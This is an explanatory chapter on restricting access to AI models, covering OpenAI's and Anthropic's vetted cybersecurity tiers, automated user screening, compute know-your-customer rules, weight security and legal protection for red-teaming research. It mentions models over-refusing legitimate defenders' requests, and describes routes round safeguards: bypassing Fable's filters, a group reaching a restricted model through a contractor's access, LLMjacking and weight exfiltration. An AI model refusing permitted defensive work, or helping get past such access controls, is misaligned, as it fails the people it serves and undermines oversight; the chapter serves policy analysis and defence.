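By 2026, the American and British governments were testing leading open models. UK AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. The assessment described what the model could do and announced no restrictions. The two governments would have had little power to stop the release, because Moonshot is a Chinese company. A ban on American releases would not have stopped Hugging Face or attackers from using GLM-5.2.

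## Controlling who may use models and machines

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't choose who uses them. If it keeps the weights private, it can still let the public use the model and can give some people more freedom than others. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic did this for cybersecurity work, where a network defender's request can look just like an attacker's.

### Between full release and no release

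Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled service without giving them the weights, with limits that depend on who they are. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) divides these limits into two groups. Use controls restrict who may use the model and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the model to get around the use controls.

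A developer can restrict how a model is used through the model's design or through the procedure for getting access. For example, to keep a language model from diagnosing illnesses, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. Google used both kinds of restriction on the facial recognition in its image service, which worked only on a set list of celebrities and only for customers Google had approved.

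Shevlane argues that a weights file is both information and a tool, so a developer who shares it can't control how people use it. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to generate text. Users either couldn't use the chatbot or found replacement code online and could then use the chatbot for anything. A developer who instead hosts the model as a service can allow some uses, block others and change the rules later.

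| Arrangement | What the user gets | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Weights, code and data | Publish a better version |
| Open weights | Weights | Publish a better version, keep the data private |
| Locked local copy | A protected program on the user's own machine | Little, once someone breaks the protection |
| Public service | Answers to queries | Filter requests, close accounts, withdraw the model |
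| Vetted service | Answers with fewer refusals | The same, and choose who gets in |
| Finished outputs only | A repair or a security alert, for example | The same, and decide what the model is asked to do |
| No release | Nothing | Everything |

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains why a company might offer only a model's finished outputs. A malicious user with direct access can try to steer the model towards harm. Anthropic's Claude Security tool runs Mythos 5, a model with strong hacking skills, in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs, so customers can't ask Mythos to write an attack. But a list of flaws in somebody else's software would also help an attacker, so the tool is safe only if customers scan their own code.

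### Weights, queries and computing

Controls on weights, queries and computing affect different attackers. Keeping weights private and limiting queries hinders people who attack the model itself, though they can still practise on a similar public model. Controls on who may rent GPUs could hinder someone who wants to train or run a large language model, but not someone who alters pictures on a laptop.

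For an open-weight model, computing is the only one of the three that anyone can still control, and controlling it helps only if the model is too large to run on an ordinary computer.

### OpenAI's Daybreak tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. SecurityBrief reported that the company later announced it was expanding the programme from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August, OpenAI split the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

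Blue is for defensive work, such as analysing malware or investigating a break-in. It makes several of OpenAI's general models refuse less often, but not Astra, the company's flagship. Individuals can apply if they are at least 18, have a paid plan, verify their identity and sign in with a hardware security key, a small device that a thief can't copy over the internet.

Red also covers penetration testing (trying to break into a system with its owner's permission) and writing exploits (working attacks on a known flaw). It gives access to models trained for cybersecurity and reduces refusals on Astra. Only organisations can apply, and the newest of these models, GPT-6 Cyber, requires separate approval.

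Customers in both tiers may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and OpenAI forbids them to resell their access or pass other people's requests through it. After approval, someone in the organisation still has to switch on the reduced refusals. Employees who don't need them can keep the ordinary safeguards, which would then also apply to anyone who stole their accounts.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives results from an internal test of how often models complete advanced hacking requests, such as getting past a login.

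| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue makes almost no difference here because the test consists of work Blue isn't meant to cover. The table measures how often a model complies with requests, not its skill, and the specialised model's advantage in skill was less consistent. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol at turning known flaws into working attacks, but Sol did best on a harder test of the same kind with the standard limit on the number of steps. Approval for Red therefore mostly gives a customer a model that complies with requests for attacks, and only sometimes one that is more skilled at carrying them out.

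### Anthropic's restricted models

Anthropic was more cautious at first. In April 2026 it gave Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, about 50 organisations that maintain important software. In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that no company, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of such a model.

In June the company released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5 to vetted organisations. Fable 5 passed some risky questions about cybersecurity and biology to another model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that about 200 firms had access to Mythos that month.

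The current versions, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone who could reliably bypass Fable's safeguards would therefore have much of the capability that the vetting is meant to reserve for defenders.

Security staff can apply for access to Mythos through a scheme with three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets these terms:

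| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
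| Main evidence | Identity and a description of the work | Professional credentials or a record of past tests | Authority to test such systems, and work that Red Team Access blocks |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |

Applicants also have to protect their own accounts. Organisations that want Red Team Access must run background checks, control the devices their staff use and limit outgoing network connections. Defense Access has allowed API keys that expire within seven days, but will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026. These rules make it harder for a thief to use an approved customer's account.

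Every tier bans denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and some other uses. Anthropic normally keeps customers' data to look for misuse, but some organisations are exempt. A security firm that wants to use the model on its clients' systems needs another approval for each service it sells.

In October, Anthropic listed reasons why an organisation might not get access. Anthropic may be unable to confirm what the organisation does, or may worry that a government could force the organisation to share the model. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Some genuine defenders will fail these tests through no fault of their own.

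### What restricted access has achieved

Anthropic says the Glasswing partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software in about a month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Anthropic model.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and published figures for each stage of the work up to 22 May:

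| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated them serious | 6,202 |
| People had checked them | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported serious flaws to the projects | 530 |
| The projects had repaired them | 75 |

Projects had repaired only about 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic notes that many of the reports were recent and that it may have missed some repairs. It also says that volunteers couldn't keep up and that some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Open models trail closed ones by only months, so restricting a model gives defenders a short head start. They lose much of it if nobody has time to write the repairs.

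These figures come from Anthropic and measure how much defenders gained. Measuring how many attackers the restrictions stopped is harder, since a rejected criminal may use another model. Neither company appears to have published how many malicious applicants it has caught or missed.

The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that people in a private online chat group reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used that person's access and information from an earlier leak to guess the model's web address. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, and Anthropic said it had found no effect on its core systems. Vetting customers more carefully would not have prevented this, because the group never applied for access.

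### Screening a million users

A company can examine a few hundred applications by hand, but it has to screen the users of a popular service mostly by machine. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 users, of whom 1,000 are malicious. An automated check catches 99% of the malicious users and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

malicious users flagged = 1,000 × 0.99 = 990

honest users flagged = 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

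Only 990 of the 10,980 flagged users, or 9%, are attackers. If the provider closed every flagged account, it would lose about ten honest customers for each attacker it removed.

A second check on flagged users can help a great deal. Before any check, the odds that a user is malicious are 1 to 999. A flag is 99 times as likely for a malicious user as for an honest one, so it raises the odds to 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. If an independent check with the same error rates also flags the user, the odds rise by another factor of 99, to nearly 10 to 1.

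| When the provider blocks a user | Attackers blocked | Honest users blocked | Attackers' share of those blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags the user | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Two independent checks both flag the user | 980 | 100 | 91% |
| Both flag the user, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 980 | 4,995 | 16% |
| Either of two independent checks flags the user | Nearly 1,000 | 19,880 | 5% |

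Requiring two flags lets 20 attackers through instead of 10, but spares almost all the honest users. Most of this benefit disappears if the checks make the same mistakes. Suppose one check flags foreign internet addresses and the other flags foreign identity papers. Both would flag many of the same honest people abroad, while a criminal with a local address and a stolen local passport would pass both.

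The few attackers who get through can still do a lot of damage, especially if one of them is a reseller.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the provider does next. Sending a suspicious question to a weaker model, as Fable 5 did, annoys an honest user much less than closing their account. Providers can therefore accept more false alarms for mild measures than for severe ones.

Screening also works better when attackers make up a larger share of applicants. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a tier that helps users write exploits, and 50 of them are malicious. The same check would flag about 50 attackers and 10 honest applicants, so about 84% of those flagged would be attackers. A company can examine those 60 applications by hand.

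### Identity checks for cloud customers

Governments could require similar checks from companies that rent out GPUs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposes this, based on the rules that make banks verify their clients' identity. At the time, American cloud companies didn't have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. A Chinese organisation that couldn't legally buy the chips could therefore use them over the internet.

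A bill introduced in July 2023 would have banned this remote use from China and Macau. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban because they expected it to push Chinese customers towards other suppliers and reduce American companies' sales. They argued that cloud access is easier to control than exports because a cloud company can cut a customer off at any time and already records how much computing each customer uses for billing. Nobody can recall an exported chip, and its owner can combine it with many others.

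Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only above a threshold, set as a total number of calculations. Providers would keep records, look for fraud and report customers who matched the government's high-risk profiles. Egan and Heim wanted the government to revise the threshold regularly, and providers to work together so that customers couldn't stay below it by splitting a job between companies.

A threshold aimed at the most capable models would miss the attackers described in earlier sections. The US executive order of October 2023 used a provisional figure of 10²⁶ calculations for some reporting duties. The earlier example of training a 300-billion-parameter model on another model's answers takes

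6 × 300 billion × 10 billion = 1.8 × 10²² calculations

This is about 5,500 times below the threshold. Training the surrogate image filter takes only about 6 × 10¹⁷ calculations. Egan and Heim designed their scheme to oversee the development of leading models, and it does not cover running finished models.

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American companies that rent out servers to verify the identity of all their foreign customers, however little computing they used, and to make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The companies would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement was based on the October 2023 order, which President Trump later revoked. The identity checks were based on an older order, but the department does not appear to have issued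 a final rule.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, and it then went to the Senate. The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreign access to restricted chips over the internet, as it already controls their export.

Identity checks work best against people who would otherwise open accounts under false names. They are much weaker against LLMjacking, in which a thief uses the account of a victim the provider has already verified. Hardware keys and short-lived credentials help more against this. Resellers create a similar gap, since the provider knows the reseller but not its customers. A rule could require resellers to check identities, but a reseller that already uses stolen payment cards is unlikely to obey it.

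Attackers can also rent from a provider in another country. Egan and Heim recognised this and wanted the United States to persuade its partners to adopt similar rules. The United States had some influence because much of the industry depended on American chips and cloud companies. But one country with plenty of GPUs and no identity checks would be enough for an attacker who needs a single server for a day.

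### Guarding the weights

Someone who steals a model's weights bypasses the developer's identity checks and query limits. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels according to which attackers each should stop.

| Security level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's rough budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | $1,000 |
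| 2 | A skilled professional working alone | $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency in a routine operation | $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state agency in a top-priority operation | $1 billion |

The RAND team recommended keeping fewer copies of the weights, giving fewer people access to them and testing the defences with simulated attacks. They thought no company could reach the fifth level quickly, and that reaching it would require new research and help from governments.

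Developers can also limit how fast data leaves the servers that hold the weights. A model with 300 billion parameters takes up about 600 gigabytes, far more than the text answers it produces. At 10 megabytes a second, an intruder could copy the file out in about 17 hours. At a hundredth of that speed it would take 69 days, giving the developer much more time to notice. The limit does not stop someone from physically removing a disk that holds the weights.

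It is hard to tell which level a company has reached. When Anthropic strengthened its security in May 2025, it said the new measures should stop most attackers, including organised criminals. It did not claim they would stop state agencies that specifically targeted the company, or highly sophisticated insiders. This is close to RAND's third level. Google DeepMind has recommended a RAND level for each of several dangerous abilities, but that isn't evidence that its own servers meet those levels. No leading developer appears to have published an independent audit in 2026 that puts it at level four or five.

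The group that reached Mythos Preview had stolen only access, not weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off.

### What the checks cost defenders

Many defenders have found that leading models often refuse their requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Hugging Face had the same trouble during the July attack and turned to an open model. A company that applies for access after a break-in may wait days or weeks, so it is better to apply beforehand. Anthropic's models can refuse even approved customers because the company is still adjusting its filters.

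The evidence that Anthropic requires for Red Team Access suits established firms. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and proof of recent work. A talented newcomer may have none of these. Individuals can't apply for the higher tiers, though they can find serious flaws too.

Where an organisation is based also affects its access. According to DW, the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 in June 2026 after a break of about two weeks. At first, only "trusted" American organisations, more than 100 of them, got it back. The government also takes part in reviewing every application for Specialized Access. A hospital in another country may face the same criminals as an American one but could wait longer for the tools to stop them.

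Applicants also give up some privacy. Individuals have to show Anthropic an original physical identity document, such as a passport, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that a contractor, Persona, holds the document and selfie, and that contracts limit how its fraud-prevention partners may use the data. These arrangements reduce the risk, but thieves might still want the collection of identity documents. Mythos customers must also normally let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, and a security team's prompts and answers may describe flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

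### The power of the gatekeeper

Axios calls Anthropic and OpenAI "kingmakers" because they help decide which security companies get the best tools. Both also compete with some of these companies. Anthropic sells its own scanner, Claude Security, and decides whether rival products may run on Mythos. It can narrow or withdraw a customer's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, but has to apply to the same company.

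Structured access doesn't have to give developers all this power. Shevlane points out that they could hand the decisions to an outside body, or that governments could regulate them. An outside body would have less reason to favour the developer's products, but it would need permission to see confidential evidence and staff who understand hacking.

Government control has its own dangers. In June 2026, after the US government imposed export controls, Anthropic took both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. The government then cleared Mythos 5 for selected organisations but kept restricting Fable 5, which had stronger safeguards. Ordinary customers who had done nothing wrong lost a product they were using.

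### Researchers and the law

Independent researchers have to probe working systems to find their flaws, and this probing can look like an attack. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) asked when such probing might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Their example was a paying customer who tests an image-recognition service.

The law forbids people to obtain information by exceeding their authorised access to a computer. In 2020 American appeals courts disagreed about what this meant. Four held that a person could exceed authorised access by using a computer for an improper purpose, which usually meant breaking an agreement or terms of service. Three held that the person had to get past a technical barrier. The law also forbids deliberately damaging a computer by sending it code or commands.

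Siva Kumar and colleagues thought that evasion was unlikely to break either rule, because the customer only sends a picture and gets a wrong answer. Model extraction was riskier, since terms of service often forbid reverse engineering. The same experiment could therefore be lawful in California, where courts read the law narrowly, but risky in Texas, where they read it broadly. This uncertainty alone could discourage research, because the law carries criminal penalties and lets companies sue.

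They predicted that the Supreme Court would choose the narrow reading, and in June 2021 it did, in *Van Buren v. United States*. The court left open whether a contract can limit a person's access or only a technical barrier can. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The workshop that Musser and colleagues reported on concluded that the anti-hacking laws did not need to be amended specifically for attacks on AI.

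A company can still sue a researcher for breach of contract or close the researcher's account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes that AI companies promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows the rules for reporting flaws. It also calls for protection against account closures, which can end a project without a lawsuit. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who qualifies, so that companies wouldn't choose their own critics. Attackers could claim to be researchers, so these bodies would have to screen applicants and would sometimes reject honest ones.
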